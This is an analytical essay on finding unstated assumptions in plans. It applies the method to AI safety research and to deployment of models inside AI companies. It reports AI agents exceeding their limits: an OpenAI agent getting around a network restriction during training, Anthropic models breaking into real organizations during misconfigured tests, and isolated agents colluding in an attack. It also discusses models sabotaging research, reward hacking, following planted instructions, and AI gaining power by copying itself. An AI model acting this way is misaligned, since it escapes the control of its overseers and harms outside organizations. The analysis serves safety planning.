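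Even so, a model that does a quarter of the research under supervision counts as in use for safety purposes, because it has access to valuable systems and its work affects later models. By their own accounts, the companies treat this as a risk. According to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused whatever internal work with the unreleased model did not meet the company's strengthened controls. It began offering the model to customers nearly four weeks later.

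Unreleased systems can also affect people outside the company. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models, one of them internal, had broken into real organizations because evaluations were misconfigured. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The environment in which these systems were used therefore included other organizations' computers, although nobody had planned this.

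If a company uses a model internally before releasing it, it has to do some safety work earlier. For example, if staff use the model for eight weeks before release and the company finishes its safety tests in week six, agents will have worked for six weeks under protections that nobody had fully tested. During that time, the company also can't rely on millions of users to discover an ability it has missed, so it needs more thorough tests of its own.

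DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, treats a model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might steal or sabotage, and recommends limited permissions, logging and monitoring. They consider sabotage of research especially difficult to prevent, because it can be hard to check whether new research is sound. These measures can stop a hostile model from causing a disaster but can't make it do its best work, so companies that want each generation of AI to help align the next have to succeed in aligning the first.

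A company has some advantages over the public in dealing with these risks. It knows who its staff are, and it can record everything its agents do and switch the agents off. It also has far fewer staff than customers, so fewer people could misuse the system. But outside researchers and regulators, who can study a released product themselves, usually learn about internal use only from the company.

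### How fast AI spreads and how much power it gains

How much this matters depends on how quickly AI changes the world outside laboratories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades. They count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and adopting those applications, and argue that each has its own limits. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganized buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

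"AI as Normal Technology" separates intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. It argues that people can limit the power of even a very capable system with familiar methods such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky take the opposite view. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarizes their positions. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research has to come first. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods and that it would cause human extinction.

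The two sides disagree partly about whether AI can gain power only if people adopt it. Critch and Krueger argue that a system could become unstoppable without superintelligence. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system might similarly copy itself, take resources or manipulate people faster than governments could act. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can reach computers nobody meant them to reach, but they are weak evidence that agents can gain lasting power, since people discovered what had happened and the companies could still pause the work.

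The other disagreement is about speed. Shah and colleagues review the economic research and find very different forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9% to US economic output over ten years. Tom Davidson estimated that it might take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of people's intellectual work, measured by economic value, to AI that can do practically all of it.

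Much depends on whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. Shah and colleagues use a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on AI software, on a fixed amount of hardware. Let A be the efficiency of the software and c the amount of hardware. The speed of improvement is then

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If λ is 1.2, the next doubling takes about 10.4 months and the one after that about 9.1. If λ is 0.83, those two doublings take about 13.5 and 15.2 months, so growth slows.

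Researchers have the best data for computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, little more than one standard error below 1. Estimates for other kinds of software had a median above 1, but were also too uncertain to settle whether r exceeds 1. The model overstates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by assuming that nobody adds hardware. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

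Anthropic's figures on its own code show how quickly people can adopt AI under favourable conditions. Its staff understand the technology, can test most programs automatically, and need no regulator's permission. A hospital has none of these advantages, so the figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation about medicine. The figures matter because an acceleration of AI research would begin in companies like Anthropic.

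The two views lead to different priorities:

| Question | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers matter most? | Accidents, misuse, inequality and other harms familiar from earlier technologies | Systems that people cannot correct or stop |
| Where should defences against misuse go? | Mainly where the harm would occur, such as in email filters | In the model and in limits on access to it, as well as where the harm would occur |
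| Who should have powerful models? | Many developers and users, so that no single failure is disastrous | A few developers who can keep them secure |
| What should researchers study? | How people adopt AI, how it fails in use, and how to make society more resilient | Alignment, oversight, and control of systems more capable than people |

Email illustrates the disagreement about misuse. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for a real advertisement or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely mainly on defences such as filters that catch fraudulent email. Such defences work less well against attacks that could do irreversible damage the first time, which are the focus of DeepMind's plan.

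Some work is useful on either view. DeepMind's plan includes using AI to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as resilience. Governments and companies can also fund several kinds of research at once. It is harder to compromise on access to a powerful model. A company that lets everyone download one can't take it back if the more pessimistic view is correct. If the company keeps the model secret and the optimistic view is correct, other people can't use it to build defences, and a few companies gain power over everyone else.

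### What the field includes and leaves out

Expectations about powerful future systems have also influenced what people call AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say that many researchers would agree with this definition but in practice often treat the field as being about catastrophes caused by future systems. They quote a well-known paper that describes the AI safety problem as the danger that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival.

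This narrower idea pushes other harms, including bias, false information, loss of privacy and economic damage, toward the edge of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers should judge all work on preventing harm by its merits, and that policy discussions should include people who study both kinds of harm. Their evidence, a set of quoted definitions and mission statements, shows that the narrower idea is common among prominent researchers and organizations, but not how much money or work it affects.

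A narrow scope can be reasonable for one plan. For example, Shah and colleagues exclude self-driving car crashes because fatal crashes with human drivers already happen regularly. But a narrow scope becomes a problem if every funder of AI safety adopts the same one and assumes that someone else is dealing with the rest.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 45% of these as purely about safety, 46% as purely about ethics and under 10% as mixed. They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

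Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within a group. The connections between groups depended on very few people and papers, with about 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of them. The separation was weaker when they shuffled the labels at random.

The result supports the idea of two communities, but the division is less sharp among individuals. By the study's classification, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. However, Roytburg and Miller identified the subjects by keywords, so an author can count as having worked on both because of a few words in one paper. They also excluded preprints, which researchers publish without waiting for peer review, so they probably missed a good deal of safety research, including plans like DeepMind's.

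Neither study counted how many safety papers assume a single system, a public release or rapid growth in power. Researchers could do this by sampling papers at random and recording who uses the system in each, how many other systems it interacts with and when its use begins. They would also have to record which papers omit any of these details, because those papers are the most likely to contain an implicit assumption.

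## How to find unstated assumptions

People who know a plan or a research field well tend to stop noticing what its documents leave out, so planners have developed methods for finding unstated assumptions. RAND developed one of these, assumption-based planning, with the US Army. Its first two steps are to find the assumptions that matter and to work out what could make them false. The other three deal with warning signs and precautions.

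### Collecting assumptions from a plan

Dewar and colleagues prefer to look for assumptions in an organization's plan for the future rather than in its current operations. Current operations usually mix several old plans with improvised changes, so the assumptions behind them are hard to identify. A plan is more likely to come with reasons, and the people who wrote it may still be available to answer questions. For the Army 21 exercise, the RAND team chose a draft concept called AirLand Battle-Future. They collected the relevant documents published by September 1990 and listed the assumptions they could find. Then they went over the list with the concept's writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, until both sides agreed on 23 assumptions.

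They also recommend reading speeches, testimony and earlier studies, and listening to people at meetings. For a research programme, the equivalents would be grant applications, conference talks and the settings of the team's tests.

A plan sometimes states both an action and the belief about the future that justifies it. Usually it states only the action, and the reader has to ask what belief would make that action the right one. This works best when the planners could sensibly have chosen otherwise. "We will stress offensive operations" is informative because an army could sensibly stress defence, so this army must expect wars that favour attack in some way. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since every army wants good soldiers. Similarly, a medical team's decision to test a device in large hospitals reveals more than its promise to make the device reliable.

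*Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an unsigned online summary of Dewar's 2002 book, recommends searching a plan for the words "will" and "must". "Will" often marks a point where the writers have settled on one future, as in "Technology will reshape the sector." "Must" marks an action they think they cannot avoid, which shows what they believe about their own abilities and limits. If they write that the logistics system must handle more goods, they have assumed that the volume of goods will increase. The summary also advises looking for expensive actions that no stated belief explains. For example, a company may be building a factory without forecasting higher demand because its managers assume spare capacity will deter competitors.

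A search for the word "will" finds only candidates for load-bearing assumptions, and many will be trivial, so the summary goes too far in treating every "will" as one. The search also misses assumptions that nobody wrote down. The designers of the lighting kit Akrich studied could have filled a specification with "will" and "must" without mentioning whether village shops stocked the right fluorescent tubes.

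Showing that a plan rests on an unstated assumption takes several pieces of evidence. To argue that the Army's concept assumed effective long-range weapons, Dewar and colleagues would point to the places where the concept relied on the weapons, explain how it would suffer without them, and note that nobody had discussed what to do if they did not work. Readers can look for the same omission in a research paper. If the results depend on some condition and the paper doesn't discuss what happens if that condition fails, the authors have probably assumed it, though it is worth asking them in case they considered the matter and left it out.

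The planners then keep the assumptions whose negation would significantly change the plan. Writing these assumptions side by side can also reveal tensions between them. The Army's concept explicitly assumed that some possible enemies would have large numbers of weapons at least as sophisticated as the Army's own. But it also relied on an unstated assumption that the United States would have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. The first assumption is a reason to doubt the second, though both could be true.

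Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 assumptions would clearly be too many to work with, but they advise against cutting the list early, because beliefs that an organization treats as facts can look the least worth examining. If planners have to shorten the list, they should involve the organization's leaders and count an assumption as important only if the plan would have to change more substantially were it wrong. Leaders may have their own reasons to leave something out. In the 1920s the Army's bureaucracy discouraged further study of tank warfare, which continued only because some officers had the political skill to protect it. Dewar and colleagues therefore suggest that planners occasionally review even the assumptions that nobody wants to discuss, in private if necessary.

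Outsiders can then check the list. In his book, Dewar recommends giving it to somebody with a different perspective and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. This invites that person to add any that seemed too obvious to include. Dewar says that some of the most critical implicit assumptions come to light this way.

### Listing what could make an assumption false

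Planners begin the second step by setting a time limit, which for Army 21 was 25 to 30 years. They then list what Dewar and colleagues call elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly occur within the time limit, and are relevant to the organization. Relevance is easy to misjudge. In Dewar and colleagues' account, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity with little connection to their profession, and Japanese companies came to dominate the market.

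An assumption can usually fail in several ways. The U.S. Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because the threat disappeared, an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Army to leave, American voters forced a withdrawal, or the United States disbanded its army. The threat did disappear. Dewar and colleagues say that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible cause, so anyone who considered only the most plausible cause would have missed it.

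To find elements of change for Army 21, the team used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinions without letting one person dominate the group. The participants imagined that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before they had to guess the Army's new roles, missions and way of operating.

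The exercise had three rounds. Each participant first wrote a list of questions alone. Next, everyone read all the questions and wrote a new list of ten. Finally, they ranked their own questions and explained how the answers would affect the Army. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All of them were at RAND, and almost half were serving officers.

The limit of ten discourages people from asking about minor details, and the yes-or-no format makes them ask about something concrete. Each question also identifies a feature of the world that an expert thinks could change and would affect the Army. The team compared these questions with its list of assumptions and chose four pairs for further study:

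| Assumption | Question about a change that could break it | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? | Can the United Nations enforce sanctions with its own military power? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? | Is there a rival superpower able to destroy the United States? |
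| The new concept will cover most of the Army's operations | Did the Army take on more missions at home? | Are there severe threats to the global environment that might lead the United States to intervene? |
| American long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? | Are projectile weapons still the main force on the battlefield? |

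The third row shows what the exercise can add, because a planner who thinks only about future enemies may never ask whether the Army will spend its time on something other than fighting.

Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for matching questions with assumptions. The people who had run the Delphi and those who had compiled the assumptions matched them by discussion. A blind spot shared by everyone at RAND could also have survived all three rounds. For this step they recommend bringing in outsiders, who may be better at imagining changes because they know less about the organization.

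They allow planners to shorten the list by risk, roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails, but prefer to keep everything plausible at this stage. The online summary of Dewar's book is stricter and calls estimating the odds of a unique event a trap. Probabilities are useful later, when deciding where to spend money, as in the example of the laboratory choosing between two problems. Using them to decide what goes on the list does more harm, because people give low probabilities to changes they have hardly thought about.

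*Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* (Iley and Bil, 2015), a paper on maintaining equipment over decades, compares assumption-based planning with methods for analysing mechanical failures and managing risk. It finds that assumption-based planning has no explicit step for identifying causes and none for reviewing assumptions once planning has ended. The first criticism seems too strong, since in the second step planners identify each distinct way an assumption could fail. The second criticism is fairer. Dewar and colleagues expect planners to repeat the process in each planning cycle, but an organization that does it only once will not notice when a safe assumption becomes doubtful.

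### Bringing together people who disagree

A planning team may overlook an assumption that all its members share, however carefully they read the plan. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff addressed this with strategic assumption surfacing and testing, a method for problems on which people favour different strategies because their assumptions conflict. The journal article *Assumptional Analysis* describes the aims of this approach as uncovering the main assumptions behind a policy, analysing their effects and challenging them.

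Suppose an American company wants to sell maize seed in Africa, and its staff disagree about how. The organizers group people who think alike and make the groups as different from each other as possible. One group wants to sell the company's existing seed, while another wants to breed new varieties. Each group works separately and asks what would have to be true of farmers, shops, pests and regulators for its own strategy to be the best.

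Each group then rates its assumptions by how important they are to the strategy and how certain they are. The first group might produce this list:

| Assumption | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| African farmers can afford the seed | High | Low |
| The existing seed resists the main local pests | High | Low |
| Shops can store the seed properly | High | High |
| Farmers will like the packaging | Low | Low |

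The first two assumptions need the most attention because the strategy depends on them and the group is not confident about either. The assumption about packaging may be just as uncertain, but the strategy hardly depends on it.

In the debate that follows, each group presents the assumptions its strategy most depends on, and the other questions them. The first group may never have considered pests until this point, but the second certainly will have, because the case for breeding new seed depends on African pests being different. An assumption that one group makes without noticing can therefore be central to the other's argument.

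After the debate, the groups look for assumptions they can all accept, then use them to design a combined strategy. If they cannot agree about the pests, they at least know that a survey would help. They might then sell the existing seed where it works and breed new varieties for other regions.

The method depends on choosing people whose assumptions differ. Both groups in the example might assume that farmers will buy fresh seed every year. If farmers instead save seed from their harvest, both strategies could lose money, and the company would not have learned of this risk from the debate.

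### Key assumptions checks and premortems

Intelligence analysts use a quicker method called a key assumptions check. They write down their main conclusion and every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. For each premise, they ask why they believe it, how confident they are, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what could make it false. They then sort the premises into those with good support, those that hold only under certain conditions, and those with little support.

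The questions are useful because a premise can seem obvious until somebody has to defend it. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011) gives the example of the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's war plan of 1914. The plan rested on the assumptions that Britain would stay out of the war and that Germany could defeat France in six weeks. An analyst doing the check would have had to explain why Britain would stay out and what might bring it in.

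Marshall, a retired American general, proposes a similar check for military operations and applies it to an evacuation of civilians from a foreign country. Planners who order soldiers to collect people at certain meeting points are assuming that the civilians can get there. If they can't, the soldiers may have to fetch them. The planners may also be counting on hired aircraft or ships, which might not be available if the country has become hostile.

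Marshall also asks how sensitive a plan is to small changes, which the negation test does not cover. The planners must estimate how many citizens of other countries they will have to evacuate. If they expect 1,000, a total of 1,050 may make little difference, while 1,500 could leave people stranded. The estimate is false in both cases, so asking what happens if it is false is not enough. Marshall proposes rating assumptions by colour for probability, sensitivity and several other qualities, but reports no test of this method.

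In a premortem, the leader of a project asks the team, before work begins, to imagine that the project has already failed. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, wanted to make it easier for people to express doubts. Someone who criticizes a plan at an ordinary meeting may look disloyal, but in a premortem everyone has the job of explaining what went wrong.

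After a premortem, the team still has to find the assumptions behind the reasons for failure. Suppose the researchers who gave students a note-taking device in Classroom 2000 had held a premortem. If somebody had written "the students spent the lecture reading messages", the team could have identified its assumption that students would use their devices only for the lecture. Other reasons, such as a lack of money, might have been unrelated to the future of the classroom.

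Nobody can know whether anyone on the team would have thought of messages. A premortem probably works best for doubts that people already have but do not express. It helps less with an assumption that nobody has noticed, because participants have to think of the failure before they can explain it. The sleeping-planner exercise has the same limit, though it at least directs attention to changes in the wider world.

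### Experiments on organized disagreement

Researchers have tested organized disagreement by giving groups a business problem and telling them how to discuss it. In a consensus group, people talk until they agree. In devil's advocacy, one side makes a proposal and the other attacks it without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second side develops a rival proposal from opposing assumptions and the two sides debate, much as in Mason and Mitroff's method.

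David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published a comparison of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in 1986. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg say that research up to then had found better strategic decisions in groups using either of the first two methods, which rely on conflict, than in consensus groups, and they use new data to explain why. Under both conflict methods, the groups' recommendations and assumptions were significantly better than the average of their individual members'. The consensus groups showed no such improvement. Conflict thus seems to help groups use what their members already know.

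Beating the average member is a fairly low standard. If four people would score 4, 5, 5 and 8 alone, their average is 5.5. A group that scores 6 beats that average, but it would have scored 8 by adopting its best member's answer.

Later results were partly different. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments, one with final-year business students and one with experienced managers, in which groups played a computer game about running a company. Groups using dialectical inquiry put their companies in a better long-term position than groups using either of the other methods. They were also more satisfied, whereas earlier experiments had found the opposite. Participants in those earlier experiments may therefore have disliked debate partly because of the task. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize past research as showing that groups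 perform better with either form of conflict than when they rely on experts without debate.

Another experiment, by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, compared real disagreement with assigned disagreement, or devil's advocacy. It involved 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, in 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, while in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Groups often look mainly for information that supports the option they prefer, and real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this. The result supports Mason and Mitroff's advice to form groups from people who hold different views. An organization in which everyone agrees may have to invite outsiders, since appointing a critic may not be enough.

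All these experiments measured how well people handled a problem a researcher had set. They did not measure whether a group found an assumption that would fail ten years later. They also did not test key assumptions checks or premortems, so they support those methods only indirectly. If a premortem makes people less confident in a plan, that is not necessarily an improvement, because the plan may have been sound.

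Researchers could test the methods more directly on old plans whose results they know but the participants do not. Each team would use a different method on the same plan, and the researchers would count how many of the failed assumptions each team had identified. They would also have to count false alarms, because a team that finds five of six failures in a list of 100 assumptions may be less useful to a manager than one that finds four in a list of 12.

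The evidence for assumption-based planning is mostly stories from its developers. Dewar says a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued strong economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished. Dewar thinks the company was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, which is plausible but impossible to check.

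Dewar and colleagues wrote that following a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They proposed to judge the method by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since planners can find a workshop useful even if it misses the assumption that later makes their plan fail.

### Testing the assumptions in a list of AI safety problems

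The negation test can be applied to a research agenda as well as a military plan. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed five problems for research on accidents, by which they meant unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Avoiding side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
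- **Avoiding reward hacking.** If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it should not simply shut off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should learn what people want even though they can check its work only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** It should not assume that methods it learned in an office are safe in a factory, or the reverse.

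Searching a paper for "will" and "must" can reveal some of its assumptions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that any powerful agent will be a complicated system in which the objective function, the formula for what it should achieve, is one part. It also says that a reward must be computed somewhere, for instance in a sensor. Both sentences contain assumptions about where the system's goals come from. The search doesn't reveal that the paper's office example has only one robot. To notice that, a reader has to ask what the example leaves out.

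The paper's assumptions about the number of systems, the training, the reward and the setting affect the five problems differently:

| Supposition | Problems that depend on it most | What later systems changed |
|---|---|---|
| One robot works in a world of people and objects | Side effects | Many AI agents now work together or encounter one another |
| The system learns by trial and error, or from labelled examples | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, and many then learn by trial and error too |
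| A designer writes the objective, or people can judge the result if they take long enough | Reward hacking, scalable oversight | Developers often train a model of people's preferences, and some work is hard for anyone to judge |
| The robot does a familiar job in one building, and nobody tries to trick it | Side effects, distributional shift | Agents use software and the Internet, where they can meet hostile material |

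Suppose the office has 50 robots from different makers. One proposal for avoiding side effects is to compare the result of a robot's action with what would have happened if it had stood still, and to penalize the difference. With 50 robots, what would have happened also depends on the other 49. Each robot could also stay within its own limit for spilled water while together they soaked the carpet. Having many robots adds a problem beyond the five, which is how to stop them from colluding or getting in each other's way. The assumption of a single system did not hold in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated and joined in an attack.

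Amodei and colleagues describe each of the five problems in terms of one system at a time. They do consider other agents when discussing possible solutions, which include systems that take other agents' interests into account and ways to train several systems to check one another.

Negating the training assumption affects safe exploration the most. A robot that learns only from recordings of good cleaners doesn't need to experiment with electrical outlets, and Amodei and colleagues suggest demonstrations as a way to reduce exploration. For a few years, large language models seemed to make the problem less pressing, because they learned most of what they knew by predicting existing text. Trial and error became important again as developers trained agents to use tools. The OpenAI agent that got around a network restriction in September 2026 did so during training, when safe exploration matters.

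The same change makes distributional shift harder to define. Amodei and colleagues describe a model that learns from one set of data and is then used on another. The difference between the two is clear enough for a robot that moves from an office to a factory. But if a model has learned from a large part of the Internet, its developers may not be able to tell which requests are new to it.

The assumption about judging results is the least obvious of the four, and it divides scalable oversight into two problems. Amodei and colleagues imagine a user who could judge a robot's cleaning after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody has time to do this for every action, so the robot has to learn from a few careful judgments and many quick signals, such as whether there is visible dirt. If the user could not judge the work even after a month, better use of a few expert judgments would not help,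 because those judgments would be wrong. Researchers would need something like the amplified oversight in DeepMind's plan, where AI systems help people find flaws. Two teams could therefore both say they work on scalable oversight while making opposite assumptions about what people can judge.

Replacing written objectives with learned ones does not eliminate reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues had already considered rewards that a system learns from people, and warned that such a reward could contain errors that another system would exploit. Researchers now look for errors in a model of human preferences as well as in a formula.

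The setting affects what counts as a side effect. An agent that works with software can delete files or send messages. A backup may restore the files, but nobody can unsend a message that someone has read. Amodei and colleagues treated attacks and deliberate misuse as separate subjects. This was reasonable for an office robot, but an agent that reads web pages may find instructions planted by an attacker. If it follows them, the harm is both an accident and a security failure, and researchers who study accidents and those who study security might each leave it to the other group.

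None of the five problems disappears when these assumptions fail. Amodei and colleagues described each problem in general terms before applying it to the robot, and said they were focusing on two kinds of learning to be concrete. The failures mainly affect which solutions look promising and what is missing from the list. Amodei and colleagues also correctly expected AI systems to become more autonomous and to work in more complex surroundings.

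This application of the test benefits from hindsight, because in 2026 it is easy to tell which assumptions are worth negating. A reader in 2016 could have found some of them, since the paper mentions other agents and explicitly sets misuse aside. The assumption that people could judge the work given enough time would have been harder to spot. For a fairer trial, several groups could apply the test to a safety plan published this year, record the assumptions they find, and in 2030 compare their lists with what has happened.

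## What to do when an assumption may fail

Once a team has found a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption, the last three steps of assumption-based planning are to identify signposts to watch for, shaping actions and hedging actions. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to make an assumption hold, or occasionally to make it fail. A hedging action prepares the team in case the assumption fails anyway.

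A picnic, for example, depends on dry weather. The organizers cannot shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. Carrying the table inside is not a hedging action, because it can wait until the rain starts.

### Royal Dutch/Shell and the price of gas

Dewar and colleagues illustrate all three steps with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, using an account by Peter Schwartz, who had led its scenario planning. In the early 1980s Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed as high as they had been for nearly ten years. An informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union helped keep prices high. If relations with the Soviet Union improved, cheap Soviet gas could push prices down.

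The planners needed a signpost for a political change that had not begun. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would open its economy only under leaders who could justify doing so, and identified politicians and economists who might fill that role. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

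Shell hedged in ways that were useful whether or not oil prices fell. It worked to lower the platform's cost, and it avoided paying high prices for other oil companies while its rivals were buying them. It also began designing a system for trading oil, in case prices started to swing. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

Shell's shaping action was research on a cleaner, high-performance gasoline that it could sell at a higher price. The research protected the narrower assumption that Shell's own gasoline would stay profitable, although it could not stop the price of oil from falling.

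The story comes from a participant, and such stories tend to leave out the signposts for futures that did not happen. Dewar and colleagues also note that Schwartz gives no details of how Shell responded after Gorbachev took power, so they have to presume that the company followed its plan.

Most signposts are less clear than Aganbegyan's appointment. In one of the futures the Army's planners imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. One UN peacekeeping mission would not show that this was happening, and even seven in a row might not. Planners have to decide beforehand how many events, and of what kind, would change their minds. Technical signposts are usually easier to read, because an enemy has to demonstrate a new weapon before fielding it, and the time between the two is roughly known. But an army can also learn about a weapon by losing tanks to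 it, as in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

### When to act

No organization can take every precaution at once. Dewar and colleagues ask planners to estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning they would get, and how long a precaution would take to have an effect. If the warning time is longer than the precaution needs, they can wait for the signpost. If there will be little or no warning, they can wait only if they could still act quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise they should consider starting now.

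Suppose an assumption could fail in 25 years and the hedge takes eight years to prepare. Even with no warning, the planners can wait 17 years before they begin. If another assumption could fail in 20 years and its hedge takes 20, they have to begin today. Mosca's inequality involves a similar comparison of the time available with the time needed. The comparison also explains why Shell started on its trading system early, since such a system takes years to design and prices can collapse in months.

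A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The best way to prevent an attack is to stand still and look fierce, and backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Something similar could happen to a company trying to persuade its industry to adopt a common standard. If rivals learn that it is also building a product that does not need the standard, they may conclude that the standard has no future.

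### Goal drift and ARC-AGI

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, which rests on five assumptions, Shah and colleagues deferred research on goal drift and attached something close to a signpost to that decision. Goal drift is a change in what a system is trying to do, caused by what it learns while working, after its developers have finished training it.

A system that learns a great deal during a task might come to understand the world in new terms and have to reinterpret its goal. Suppose an agent has the goal of protecting a company's customers, and discovers halfway through a long task that most of them are other AI agents. It has to work out whether its goal covers them, which its training may not have settled. If such learning became powerful enough, safety training might no longer be a good guide to how the system would behave.

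Shah and colleagues thought that systems were far from learning this well from context, the material in front of them during a task. They cited Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2020 that AI would probably lag behind people at this kind of learning for a long time. They named ARC-AGI, a benchmark built to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the same skill. They also argued that the design of current models limits how much sequential reasoning those models can do. They wanted researchers to keep monitoring the skill to notice if goal drift became more plausible, but they did not say what score would end the deferral.

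ARC-AGI has since become much harder. In the first two versions, a system sees a few solved examples of a puzzle and has to infer the rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls this passive intelligence. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games on a grid of coloured squares. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, which is closer to the skill that matters for goal drift. The score compares the number of moves a system needs with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than the baseline.

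Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model could see brief notes from earlier, but had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes each game's rules as a program, tests it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

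By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and condenses long records. The main scores are as follows:

| Date | System | Test | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2, private set | Competition software with limited computing power | 24% |
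| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (announced by Google) | ARC-AGI-2 | None for games, since the puzzles are static | 77.1% |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | Official | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public set | Official | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public set | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
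| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public set | Schema | 95.4%, unverified |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | Standard | 62.7% |
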